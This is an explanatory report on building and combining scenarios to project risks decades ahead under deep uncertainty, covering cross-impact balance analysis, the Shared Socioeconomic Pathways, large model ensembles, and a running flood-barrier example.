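# Projecting Risks Decades Ahead with Scenarios Under Deep Uncertainty

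## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it call for scenarios?

Long-range risk projection tries to estimate how large a danger may become several decades from now, further ahead than most people trust a forecast. Suppose a port city wants a flood barrier across the mouth of its estuary that will serve for eighty years. The right height depends on how far the sea will rise, and the engineers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about how ice sheets melt. The barrier's value depends on how many people will live behind it and what they will own. New building methods might reduce the damage from floods or make the barrier easy to raise later, in which case a low one would do for now. The port, the householders on the low ground and the people who fish the estuary also want different things from the barrier, so even a perfect description of the city in eighty years would not settle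 which design is best.

Researchers call this condition deep uncertainty. They usually respond by setting out many combinations of assumptions about the future instead of seeking one best forecast. They then work out what would follow from each combination and look for choices that do tolerably well across most of them. They have developed these methods mainly in studies of climate, water, energy and floods.

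### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the older distinction in 1921, between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer with a century of tide records faces risk in roughly this sense, because she can estimate how often a surge tops three metres, multiply that frequency by the damage and set a premium, but nobody has such a record for the sea level of the next century.

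Lempert, Popper and Bankes widened the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study from the American research institute RAND. They took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk in which the economist Kenneth Arrow described the position of climate policymakers, but the definition is their own. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects the parts of the system, the probabilities of its key quantities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough to make it deep. The definition also covers groups whose members are each sure of themselves but disagree. If one oceanographer is certain of half a metre of sea-level rise and another is certain of two metres, the council they advise is deeply uncertain.

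It helps to see exactly what goes missing. In standard decision theory, as Helgeson explains in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), a decision starts from a table. Each row is an action (a barrier of three metres, or four, or five), each column is a state of the world (slow sea-level rise, fast rise), and each cell holds the consequence of that action in that state. The decision-maker scores action *i* by

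score(*i*) = p₁·u(cᵢ₁) + p₂·u(cᵢ₂) + … + pₘ·u(cᵢₘ)

and picks the highest score. Here pⱼ is the probability of state *j*, cᵢⱼ is the consequence, and u is its utility, a number for how good that consequence is. Without agreed probabilities there are no p's to put in. Without an agreed model nobody can fill in the c's, because nobody can say what a four-metre barrier would lead to. A quarrel over values removes u. Decision theorists do have rules for some of these gaps, such as judging each action by its worst consequence. Helgeson points out that those rules still presuppose the finished table, whereas people who advise on real decisions under deep uncertainty put much of their effort into deciding which rows and columns belong in it.

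### Levels of uncertainty

Knight's two categories are coarse. In 2003 the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance, with four levels in between. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) apply this scale separately to the outside world, the model of the system, the system's outcomes, and the weights people give those outcomes.

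| Level | Outside world | Model | Outcomes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future | One model without chance elements | A single estimate for each | One set |
| 2 | Several futures with probabilities | One model with chance elements | A confidence interval for each | Several sets with probabilities |
| 3 | A few plausible futures | A few models | A limited range | A limited range |
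| 4a | Many plausible futures | Many models | A wide range | A wide range |
| 4b | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In their examples, postal delivery is Level 1, since the past is a good guide to it, and choosing a supermarket queue is Level 2. Keeping an umbrella in the car is a way to deal with a Level 3 problem. Level 4 is deep uncertainty. At 4a, people can still put bounds on the future with a large set of plausible cases, while at 4b they know only that they do not know. One project can involve several levels. For the barrier, next week's tides are Level 1, the storms of the next ten years are perhaps Level 2, and the sea level and population eighty years out are 4a at best.

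Conventional scenario planning, in which a group writes three or four stories about the future and looks for a policy that works in most of them, belongs at Level 3 on this scale. It assumes that a few futures cover the range of what could happen. Marchau and colleagues warn that the harm may be large if this assumption is wrong, and they cite research that found scenario writers stayed close to business as usual. The border between Level 3 and Level 4a is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that three stories about the end of the century cover everything that matters for a flood barrier. This is the main reason analysts who take deep uncertainty seriously want many more scenarios than a group can write in a planning workshop.

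### Scenario, projection and forecast

People use these three words loosely, often for the same chart, and the differences matter when someone later asks who was right.

A scenario is a coherent set of assumptions about the factors that shape the future, with no claim that they will come true. For a coastal city, one scenario might be that the sea rises by a metre in eighty years, the city doubles in size, and the price of pumping halves. A projection is the outcome that a model calculates for a given scenario, such as average flood losses of $200 million a year with a three-metre barrier. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that losses will pass $200 million a year by the end of the century. The city's eventual losses are direct evidence for or against the forecast, but they are evidence against the projection only if the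 sea level, the city's size and the price of pumping turned out roughly as the scenario assumed.

The emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, illustrate this difference on a large scale. The IPCC's experts wrote four storylines, which differed in how far the world integrates and how much weight people give the environment relative to the economy. Modelling teams then turned the storylines into 40 quantified scenarios using six integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate. The resulting greenhouse gas emissions paths are projections, with no forecast of which one the world will follow. Lempert and colleagues add that the storylines needed consensus at the United Nations, and that none of them is deeply unpleasant. A set of scenarios can leave out bad futures for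 reasons unrelated to their plausibility.

Even specialists define "scenario" differently. Lempert and colleagues include the decision-maker's own strategy, so two barrier designs in the same future count as two scenarios. In this report, a scenario includes only the assumptions about the future.

### Drivers, outcome measures and the XLRM scheme

To get from a scenario to a projection, an analyst has to settle what goes into the model and what comes out. Researchers at RAND sort this with four letters. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside the decision-maker's control, and for the barrier these include sea level, population and the price of pumps. L stands for policy levers, the actions open to the decision-maker: how high to build, when, and whether to leave foundations strong enough to build higher later. M stands for the measures by which people judge the result. R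 stands for the relationships that connect the rest, which in practice means the model. In symbols,

M = R(X, L).

A driver is any factor whose future course affects the outcome. Most drivers in a long-range study are X's, but a lever can be a driver too, and whether a driver is an X or an L depends on who is deciding. National emissions policy, for example, is an X for the port city and an L for the national government. The outcome measure, or M, is the quantity that a study projects, and the choice of measure can change how well a policy appears to perform. A barrier may keep average yearly losses low by stopping many small floods, yet still fail in the one great storm that kills people. In their demonstration study of sustainable development across the twenty-first century, Lempert and colleagues scored every future on four measures to represent people with different values.

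Under deep uncertainty, the R is in doubt as well as the X's. The best-known example is World3, a model of the world economy with 149 equations and tables. A team built it in the early 1970s for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, politicians and business leaders. In its runs, growth outstripped the Earth's resources within a century and collapse followed. Economists objected that the model had no prices, and that in a real economy rising prices push people to use less of a scarce resource or to replace it. Other critics objected that the model assumed slow technical progress, and said that a modeller using the same equations in 1900 would have predicted catastrophe in the twentieth century. Nobody could settle the argument by checking the model's projections against data, because they extended decades into the future.

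### Why a single best estimate misleads

The city's planners could run the model once with the most likely value of every X and build for the result. This often works well over a few years, but small errors grow over eighty. If the property behind the barrier gains 2 per cent in value each year, it will be worth 4.9 times as much after eighty years. At 1 per cent the figure is 2.2 times, and at 3 per cent it is 10.6. An error of one percentage point changes the five-year figure by about 5 per cent and the eighty-year figure by more than a factor of two.

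Flood losses are the product of three uncertain factors: the value of the property, the chance of a flood in a given year, and the share of the property that a flood destroys. If the estimate of each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimated loss is wrong by a factor of eight. Using the middle growth rate also doesn't give the average outcome. Someone who thinks the three growth rates are equally likely should expect property value to grow 5.9-fold on average, compared with 4.9-fold at the middle rate, because the high rate raises the average more than the low rate lowers it.

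These errors are in numbers the planners included, but often the damage comes from something they left out. Marchau and colleagues report that most of the traffic studies for the Channel Tunnel did not account for competition from low-cost airlines or for how ferry companies would change their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

Asking more experts does not obviously improve long-range forecasts. In 1964, T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND surveyed a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds, read one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. Lempert and colleagues count seven of the panel's eight specific forecasts for the year 2000 as failures, including mining on the Moon, regional control of the weather and a universal language. The method is good at producing agreement,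 but agreement among people who share the assumptions of their time is weak evidence about what will happen 36 years later.

A forecast can also harm the plan that people build on it. Helgeson describes planners who first predict the local climate in detail and then devise options to suit the likely outcomes. If the prediction is overconfident, they end up comparing too narrow a set of options. Lempert and colleagues add a political difficulty: where the evidence allows many probabilities, each party will choose the ones that favour the policy it already wanted. (Some researchers reply that experts should publish probabilities anyway, since others will otherwise invent worse ones.)

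Forecasts are still useful, and a city deciding how many sandbags to store for the winter should use one. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods take time and money, and they recommend using them when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the decision-maker has many options.

### From Kahn's stories to exploratory models

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began writing accounts of the future as if they had been written by people living in it. He called them scenarios, a word he reportedly picked up when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it in favour of "screenplay". Kahn combined these stories with figures. His book *The Next 200 Years* (1976) projects population, resources and economic growth to 2176, and argues that the whole world can reach an adequate standard of living. But the book describes only one path, so a reader who doubts Kahn's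 assumptions learns nothing from it about the alternatives.

Pierre Wack began developing scenarios as a practical guide to strategy at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the 1973 oil shock drew other companies to the method. Lempert and colleagues repeat the well-known claim that Shell coped better with the fall in oil prices in the 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a fall. The evidence for such benefits is anecdotal, and most of it comes from Shell. Lempert and colleagues also argue that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories in which small changes accumulate. A handful of narratives may therefore be a poor guide to planning flood barriers, since the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year.

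The other origin of these methods is computer modelling. In April 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged advocates of the institute's combat simulations to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying their models were there to provide insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

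Steven Bankes, also at RAND, proposed treating each model run as an experiment that shows what one set of assumptions implies, and making many runs with many models. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) describes an imaginary combat model whose builders try to include everything. It has several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases, and they eventually abandon it and start work on its successor. He thought the mistake was treating a model that nobody can validate as though it could predict. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) explained to a wider readership the distinction between models that package established knowledge for prediction and models that help people reason when uncertainty is large.

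Exploratory models can still help decide a question. If a four-metre barrier pays for itself even under the slowest sea-level rise that any of the engineers will defend, and faster rises only add to its benefits, the city can prefer it to no barrier without agreeing on any probabilities. By 2003 computers were cheap enough for Lempert and colleagues to propose robust decision making, a method that searches ensembles for plans that perform acceptably across a wide range of assumptions. An ensemble is a large set of model runs that differ in their assumptions, with anything from hundreds to millions of members. Bankes had already acknowledged that nobody can search all plausible models. An ensemble is also limited to futures that its builders' equations can produce, so if no version of the barrier model allows the port to lose its trade and the city to shrink, that future will be missing however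 many runs are made.

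## How are scenarios of the distant future built?

Before analysts can run a model of the flood barrier, they have to decide which sea levels, city sizes and pump prices to put into it, and which of these can sensibly go together. Ten drivers with three states each, such as low, medium and high, make 59,049 combinations. That is far more than a council can read about, and many of them make no sense. Some analysts have a group of experts meet and choose the combinations. Others ask experts to judge small parts of the problem, then use a computer to combine their judgments.

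### Two axes and four stories

The most common approach builds scenarios around two drivers, or forces that could shape the future. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) describes how it works. A group of experts lists the drivers, chooses the two uncertainties it considers most important, and gives each two opposite outcomes, such as "strong" and "weak". Combining these outcomes produces four quadrants. The group then writes a story for each quadrant, choosing states for the remaining drivers that suit it.

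An example in a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guide puts the pace of technological adoption on one axis and social cohesion on the other, which gives four scenarios. Fast adoption leads to an inclusive digital world if society is cohesive, and to a world of technological elites and marginalised communities if it is divided. Slow adoption leaves a cohesive society united but stagnant, and a divided society with little innovation.

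The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) uses two such axes, globalised or regional and conventional or sustainable development, and places one storyline in each of the four quadrants. It then sets six further trends for each storyline, including population, economic growth and the carbon intensity of energy (the carbon released per unit of energy). A2, the regional and conventional quadrant, is a world of self-reliance and local identities, with slow economic growth, a large population and continued dependence on cheap fossil fuels. B1, the globalised and sustainable quadrant, has the opposite trends.

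This is cheap and quick, and a group can imagine a sudden break that no extrapolation of past trends would produce. But it explores very few of the possible futures. If each of the six further trends could only be high or low, there would be 64 ways to complete a quadrant. A group usually writes one, and another group might well write a different one. Joseph Alcamo, who introduced the practice of pairing such stories with computer models, conceded that outsiders can rarely reproduce a storyline because its writers leave their assumptions unstated.

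People also tend to set their extremes too close to the middle. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a review of ten studies in which participants gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. In the median study, the answer fell outside the range about 30 per cent of the time. Group discussion doesn't reliably correct this, because senior or talkative members can sway the rest. Planners also disagree about what the four quadrants are for. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* contrasts two interpretations within a single school of scenario planning.

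### Striking out what cannot coexist

General morphological analysis keeps more drivers in play. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer working in California, developed it in the 1940s, partly to search for new designs of jet engine, and planners later took it up for scenarios. The analysts list the drivers that matter and a few possible states for each. They go through the states two at a time and ask whether both could hold in the same world. If not, they strike out every combination that contains the pair, and whatever survives is a candidate scenario. (The UK government built its scenarios for advanced AI by this method.)

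Judging pairs of states takes less work than judging complete scenarios. Five drivers with three states each make 243 combinations but only 90 pairs of states, which a group can judge in a day or two. Rejecting a pair eliminates the 27 combinations that contain it.

A yes or no for each pair is crude, though. A panel might rule out "the port shrinks and the city's population grows" because people leave when the jobs go. They usually do, but something else about the city might keep them there, and the panel would never consider that case.

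### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) replaces the yes-or-no judgment with a score, so that influences on the same driver can outweigh one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published it in full in 2006 and proved many of its mathematical properties in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). Experts score how each state of each driver would directly affect each state of every other driver, using a positive number if it promotes that state, a negative number if it hinders it, and zero if it has no direct effect. A scale from −3 to +3 is usually enough.

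Write C*ᵢⱼ*(*k*, *l*) for the score that state *k* of driver *i* gives to state *l* of driver *j*. A scenario *z* picks one state for each driver, and *zᵢ* is the state it picks for driver *i*. To test the scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that reach each state *l* of driver *j* from the states picked for the other drivers:

θ*ⱼ*(*l*) = Σ C*ᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over all drivers *i* other than *j*.

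The scenario is consistent if, for every driver *j*, no state has a higher total than the chosen one: θ*ⱼ*(*zⱼ*) ≥ θ*ⱼ*(*l*) for every *l*.

Suppose a panel considers three drivers for the port city: trade through the port, the city's population, and legal protection of the estuary. The panel thinks growing trade attracts people (+1) and builds some support for strict protection (+1), because a busier port pollutes more. A rising population supplies workers for the port (+1) and voters who want clean water (+2). Strict protection holds back trade by limiting dredging (−2), but it makes the city a better place to live (+2). The panel gives opposite states opposite scores.

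| Influence of ↓ on → | Trade grows | Trade shrinks | Population rises | Population falls | Protection strict | Protection lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade grows | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trade shrinks | | | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Population rises | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Population falls | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Protection strict | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | | |
| Protection lax | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | | |

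A planning workshop might well start with the scenario in which trade grows, population rises and protection is strict. It would then add the scores in those three rows. "Population rises" gets +1 + 2 = +3 and "protection strict" also gets +3, so both pass. But "trade grows" gets +1 − 2 = −1, while "trade shrinks" gets +1, so the scenario fails. Its inconsistency is 2, the gap between the two totals for trade.

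If we change trade to "shrinks", the total for "trade shrinks" is still +1, since a driver doesn't influence itself. "Population rises" gets −1 + 2 = +1 against −1 for "falls", and "protection strict" also gets +1 against −1. Each of the three states has a higher total than its alternative, so this scenario is consistent. It describes a residential city with a clean estuary and a declining port. The only other consistent scenario of the eight is its opposite, a busy port with lax rules and a falling population. Shrinking trade does push people away in the panel's scores, as the morphological panel assumed, but the attraction of a clean estuary outweighs it.

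In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly. Their opinions are linked through their acquaintances, which would be easy to miss for someone judging the pairs one at a time.

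Analysts can test every combination of driver states, or start with one combination and repair it by moving each inconsistent driver to its highest-scoring state, repeating until nothing changes. One such step turns the workshop's favourite scenario for the port into the residential city. If the analyst changes every inconsistent driver at once, four of the eight starting points end up in a cycle between two inconsistent combinations. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order of the changes, which all lead to the same consistent scenarios but not always to the same cycles.

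Lloyd and Schweizer put the practical limit for a complete search at about ten billion combinations on the computers of the time. A German study of obesity used 43 factors with two states each, which gives about 8.8 trillion combinations, so the researchers had to sample them at random.

### Turning stories into numbers

A consistent scenario describes the future only in words such as "high" and "strict". Climate researchers convert these words into quantities, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, using a procedure called "story and simulation". Writers describe a future, modellers choose numbers that fit the description, and an integrated assessment model calculates the consequences for energy, land use and emissions. If the results contradict the story, the writers and modellers revise the story or the numbers and run the model again.

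For the 2000 scenarios, the storylines were also the main safeguard against assumptions that don't fit together. The IPCC gives the example of combining rapid technological change with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes, which its literature review suggested would be inconsistent. But a storyline can be quantified in more than one way. The IPCC reports that some modelling teams quantified all four storylines and others fewer. Some teams used common figures for population, economic growth and final energy use, while others chose their own interpretations. Even when teams used the same main inputs, their results varied considerably.

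The way the scenarios were presented was also open to negotiation. Within the A1 storyline, the modellers had developed one path that relied on coal and another on unconventional oil and gas. The IPCC merged them into a single fossil-intensive group while approving the summary for policymakers.

### The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

When climate researchers replaced these scenarios, they worked backward, first asking what kinds of world would make climate change hard to deal with. They chose two dimensions: how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and how hard it would be to live with a changed climate (adaptation). They marked out five regions of this space, one for each corner and one for the middle, and looked for social and economic trends that would lead to each. Groups of experts wrote the narratives, which demographers then turned into population projections for each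 country and economists into projections of national income.

Six modelling teams put these figures into their integrated assessment models. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (Zhang, 2026) counts 126 publicly available scenarios from the exercise, which extend to 2100. Some are baselines with no climate target, and in others the modellers added policies to meet one. The targets are levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activity causes the Earth to retain, measured in watts per square metre. The last column of the table gives the typical forcing in 2100 in the baselines.

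| Pathway | The world it describes | Mitigation | Adaptation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Good schooling, falling inequality, low population growth, cleaner consumption | Easy | Easy | 5 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Past trends broadly continue | Medium | Medium | 6.5 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Nationalism, weak institutions, slow economic growth, high population growth in poor countries | Hard | Hard | 7 |
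| SSP4, inequality | A skilled, well-connected elite and a large population left behind | Easy | Hard | 6.5 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Rapid growth and good schooling on cheap fossil fuels | Hard | Easy | 8.5 |

SSP2 and SSP4 have about the same baseline forcing, but mitigation is easier in SSP4 because its elite has the technology and organisation to cut emissions if it decides to. The narrative writers considered that capacity as well as emissions when judging how hard mitigation would be. In SSP5, people could afford to adapt with sea walls and air conditioning, but mitigation would be hard because their whole economy would depend on the fossil fuels they would need to give up.

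Four of the six teams modelled all five pathways, but one left out SSP4 and SSP5 and another left out SSP3 and SSP4. An average over all 126 scenarios therefore gives SSP4 less weight for reasons unrelated to its plausibility. The baselines deliberately leave out both climate policy and the effects of climate change on society, so that researchers can add these and measure the difference. The SSPs' designers called the baselines hypothetical starting points rather than plausible scenarios in their own right.

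### Testing the storylines for consistency

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied CIB to the IPCC's four older storylines. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set had too few futures in which development relied heavily on carbon. Lloyd and Schweizer report that the test covered 1,728 combinations of states. Far more of the high-emission futures than the low-emission ones were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, even when Schweizer and Kriegler repeatedly changed the scores. The sustainable futures were this consistent only when the scores gave global environmental policy a strong influence.

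This is good evidence that a group working with two axes can miss a whole region of possibilities. It is weaker evidence that high emissions were more likely, although Lloyd and Schweizer come close to claiming that, with "more likely" in quotation marks. The number of consistent scenarios depends on how the analyst divides up the drivers. If the port panel split "lax protection" into "no rules" and "rules that nobody enforces", with identical scores, lax protection would appear in two of three consistent scenarios instead of one of two, even though nothing in the city had changed.

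Schweizer and another colleague later applied CIB to the SSPs while the SSPs were still being written. A survey of 25 experts yielded 13 drivers with three states each, or about 1.6 million combinations. The matrix needed 1,404 scores. Each expert scored only the part in their own field, usually entering at least 108 scores an hour. The 1,000 most consistent combinations included all five types of world, but in 850 of them the challenges to mitigation and adaptation were similar in size, leaving only 150 for the mixed worlds of SSP4 and SSP5. Quality of government mattered a great deal for adaptation, although few of the experts had any experience modeling it.

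Collecting this many judgements from experts takes a lot of time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the experts with AI systems in a study covering 2025 to 2050. This saves time but makes it harder to tell whose beliefs the scores represent.

### Can a consistency test delete the future that arrives?

The scores in the matrix reflect what people believe now, whoever fills it in. The scenario researchers Postma and Liebl noticed that events often happen that scenario builders had excluded as inconsistent or even logically impossible. Lloyd and Schweizer cite this in favour of CIB, because a search through very many combinations is less likely to overlook a surprising future than a group writing four stories. But it also counts against any method that discards futures for being inconsistent. For example, many economists in the 1960s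 thought that inflation tended to fall when unemployment rose, and the reverse. A panel of them would probably have given a strongly negative score to high inflation with high unemployment, yet several rich countries had both in the 1970s.

Defenders of CIB reply that an informal group relies on present beliefs just as much and leaves no record of them. With a published matrix, a critic can change one score and run the test again. Suppose someone doubts that strict protection harms the port at all, and changes that score from −2 to 0 and the matching score for lax protection from +2 to 0. The two consistent scenarios then fail, and the workshop's favourite, in which everything goes well, and its mirror image pass instead. At −1, all four pass. The panel now knows which question to argue about, but also that its picture of the distant future depends on one number it may have no good way to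 measure.

Another reply is that the test ranks scenarios and doesn't have to delete any. The analyst decides how much inconsistency to tolerate, and in the SSP study the best 1,000 combinations included many slightly inconsistent ones. Supporters add that CIB also produces surprises, such as the importance of good government, though I think this only partly answers the objection.

The finding about government came from adding up many influences that the experts already believed in. The combination of high inflation and high unemployment was a surprise about a single pair, so adding up influences would not have revealed it to people who had scored that pair wrongly.

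Analysts can guard against wrong scores by drawing many versions of the matrix at random. Ross (2026) does this in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, using simulations that also include shocks. Random draws help if their range includes the true influence, but they can't add a driver that is missing from the list.

The consistency test also favours stable worlds. In a consistent scenario no driver is under pressure to change, which suits trends that last for decades but not wars, financial panics or the years after a port closes. A city may suffer its worst losses in such unstable periods, and an analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios will tend to exclude them.

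Some defenders of the two-axis method reject the comparison. They think a scenario should get people to prepare, so a vivid story that managers act on is more useful than a well-documented matrix that they ignore. Lloyd and Schweizer limit their argument to scientific assessments such as the IPCC's, and exclude business and military planning. They base it partly on a review of 136 studies in which formulas almost always matched or beat professional judgement. Those studies covered outcomes such as parole violations and psychiatric diagnoses, where researchers could soon check who was right. Nobody has a comparable record for scenarios of the next century. Other researchers choose scenarios mainly for how much they differ from one another, which makes an awkward but possible future more likely to stay in the set.

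## How are social and technological scenarios combined to project a risk?

Analysts use a chain of models to convert a scenario such as "the city grows and the world keeps burning coal" into annual flood losses in dollars. Assumptions about population, income and technology go into an integrated assessment model, which calculates greenhouse gas emissions. A climate model uses the emissions to estimate warming, and other models estimate the resulting changes in rainfall, river flow or sea level. A damage model then combines the resulting floods with a map of people and property to estimate losses. Population and income are used at both ends of the chain because they affect both emissions and how much a flood could destroy.

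### From population and income to emissions

Some integrated assessment models consist of a few equations. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, use a small one whose steps are easy to follow. World population grows towards a ceiling of uncertain height. The population supplies labour, which together with capital and productivity determines economic output, and output per person in turn affects population growth. The economy produces this output with a mix of four technologies: a pre-industrial one that emits no carbon, one resembling coal, a cleaner one resembling oil and gas, and an advanced one that is again carbon-free. In outline,

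emissions = output × Σ (share of technology *k* × carbon per unit of output from technology *k*).

If output doubles while the carbon-free share rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and average emissions per unit from the rest of the mix stay the same, total emissions do not change. Projected emissions therefore depend heavily on how quickly the carbon-free technology spreads. Past data provide little evidence about that speed because the technology has not spread far yet.

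The Global Change Assessment Model (GCAM), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, is much larger. It divides the world into 32 economic regions and 283 agricultural zones. For every five-year step, it adjusts prices until supply equals demand in all its markets, and it divides market share among technologies according to their relative profits. A simple climate model then converts the emissions of 24 gases into radiative forcing. Unlike the small model, GCAM takes population and national income as fixed inputs, so economic growth doesn't slow even if farming fails in a run.

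### The grid of societies and warming levels

Detailed climate models take a lot of computing time, so researchers do not run one for every account of society. They use a standard set of Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), each named after its forcing in 2100, and pair them with the SSPs in a grid of five societies by several levels of forcing. *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios* (Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer, 2016) describes the logic of this pairing: very different societies can arrive at the same forcing, so the same forcing can have very different effects on people.

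To fill a cell, a modelling team starts from the baseline of an SSP and adds climate policy, usually a carbon price, until the forcing in 2100 falls to the target. Policy can only lower the forcing, so an SSP has no cells above its baseline. SSP1, with a baseline of about 5, has no cells at 6.0 or 8.5, and only SSP5 reaches 8.5.

Cells at the other end are empty because models could not reach the forcing target. Riahi (2017), an overview of the SSPs, reports that many models could not bring forcing down to 2.6 in the pathways where mitigation is hard. GCAM could not bring it down even to 4.5 in SSP3. Modeling teams call such cells infeasible, but the word means different things in different models. In GCAM it means that the program found no solution to its equations, which is a weaker claim than that no real society could reach the target.

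Other cells are missing because two of the six teams left out some pathways. The filled cells also differ greatly in the effort they would require from society. In Riahi's overview, the carbon price needed to reach 2.6 varies about threefold between pathways, partly because baseline emissions in 2100 range from 25 to more than 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Climate researchers revise the emission levels from time to time. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, the set published in April 2026 contains seven scenarios. The highest has lower emissions than its predecessor, whose plausibility researchers had disputed for years, and the lowest has higher emissions than the previous lowest. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new high scenario, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers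 (IAMC). Because "high emissions" no longer means the same thing in an old flood study and a new one, comparing them requires checking the emission figures each one used.

### Taking the pathways apart

Each SSP combines several assumptions, so if a model projects a bad outcome for SSP3, an analyst can't tell from that result alone which of them caused it. A factorial design separates their effects. The analyst splits the scenarios into parts, called factors, gives each factor two or more levels, and runs the model for every combination of levels.

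*AutoCF* (2026) uses the simplest way to combine a flood's three sources, the sea, the rain and the rivers. It switches each one on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 simulations. With rain alone, water at least 30 centimetres deep covered 5,156 square kilometres and reached 1.405 million people. With all three sources, it covered 5,285 square kilometres and reached 1.434 million. Rain alone was enough to produce 98 per cent of the exposure, which would have been hard to learn from only the simulation with all three sources.

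*Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (Lamontagne and colleagues, 2018) likewise splits the SSPs into six factors. Four of these (population and income, energy demand, farming and land use, and the cost of fossil fuels) have five levels each, one for each SSP. The cost of low-carbon energy has three levels and carbon capture has two, because several SSPs share the same assumptions about them. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 3,750 combinations, including the five standard SSPs.

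They then ran every world through GCAM under nine carbon-price regimes. One had no carbon price, and the other eight combined a high or low long-term price with different degrees of international coordination on energy and on land use. Of the 33,750 runs, 33,126 had a solution.

With so many runs, the team could select those with the same outcome and look for what they had in common. Among the runs that ended near a forcing of 4.5, the 100 with the most expensive climate policy all used SSP3's assumptions about population and income, and 96 of them also used its assumptions about farming. In these runs, 12.7 billion people depend on farmland whose yields have barely improved. They clear forest to grow food, and the rest of the economy has to offset the resulting emissions with expensive technology.

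At a forcing of 6.0, all 163 of the most expensive runs instead combined SSP3's farming with the population and income of SSP5, the richest pathway. These worlds have far fewer people, but those people can afford to eat a lot of meat, and poor yields again mean clearing land. None of the five standard SSPs contains this combination, so a study limited to them would have missed the worst cases at this forcing level.

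Some worlds reached 6.0 with no carbon price. All of them had the population and income of SSP3 or SSP4, in which much of Africa stays poor, and none had SSP3's fossil fuel costs, under which coal becomes much cheaper. Four fifths also had SSP1's low energy demand, and the rest had SSP1's productive farming. Without climate policy, poverty in Africa limited warming because poor people use little energy, but it also made climate policy more expensive. This fits poorly with the SSPs, which label each society as easy or hard for mitigation before anyone has chosen a policy or a target.

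A panel using cross-impact balances might have rejected a rich world with backward farms. Lamontagne and colleagues prefer to generate scenarios first and judge their plausibility afterwards, which keeps surprising combinations in the analysis but also, as they concede, some unlikely ones. There is a particular reason to doubt the rich world with backward farms, because income is a fixed input to GCAM and bad harvests never make anyone in the model poorer. The runs also cannot show whether the number of people or their poverty does more to raise the cost in the SSP3 worlds, because population and income are combined in one factor.

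The other drawback is the number of runs. Snyder, Tebaldi and Lamontagne, in slides about later work with GCAM, call large ensembles potentially inefficient because many of the factors turn out not to matter. They propose training a deep-learning model to imitate GCAM and quickly identify the regions worth simulating in full. Wessel, Iyer and colleagues (2024) still used a large ensemble in *Large ensemble exploration of global energy transitions under national emissions pledges*, applying it to the emissions targets that governments had announced.

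### From warming to flood losses

To get from emissions and forcing to a risk to particular people, flood researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (2026) defines the hazard as the flood itself, described by its severity and probability, and exposure as the people and property in its way. Vulnerability is how badly a given flood harms those people and that property. ClimateChangePost, a website on climate impacts, relates the three to the common formula for risk, probability times consequences: a changing hazard alters the probability, and exposure and vulnerability together determine the consequences.

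The usual outcome measure is average damage per year. Suppose the port city has a 10 per cent chance each year of a small flood that costs $100 million, a 1 per cent chance of a large one that costs $1 billion, and a 0.1 per cent chance of an extreme one that costs $4 billion. The average is 10 + 10 + 4 = $24 million a year. A barrier that stops the small and large floods reduces the average to $4 million.

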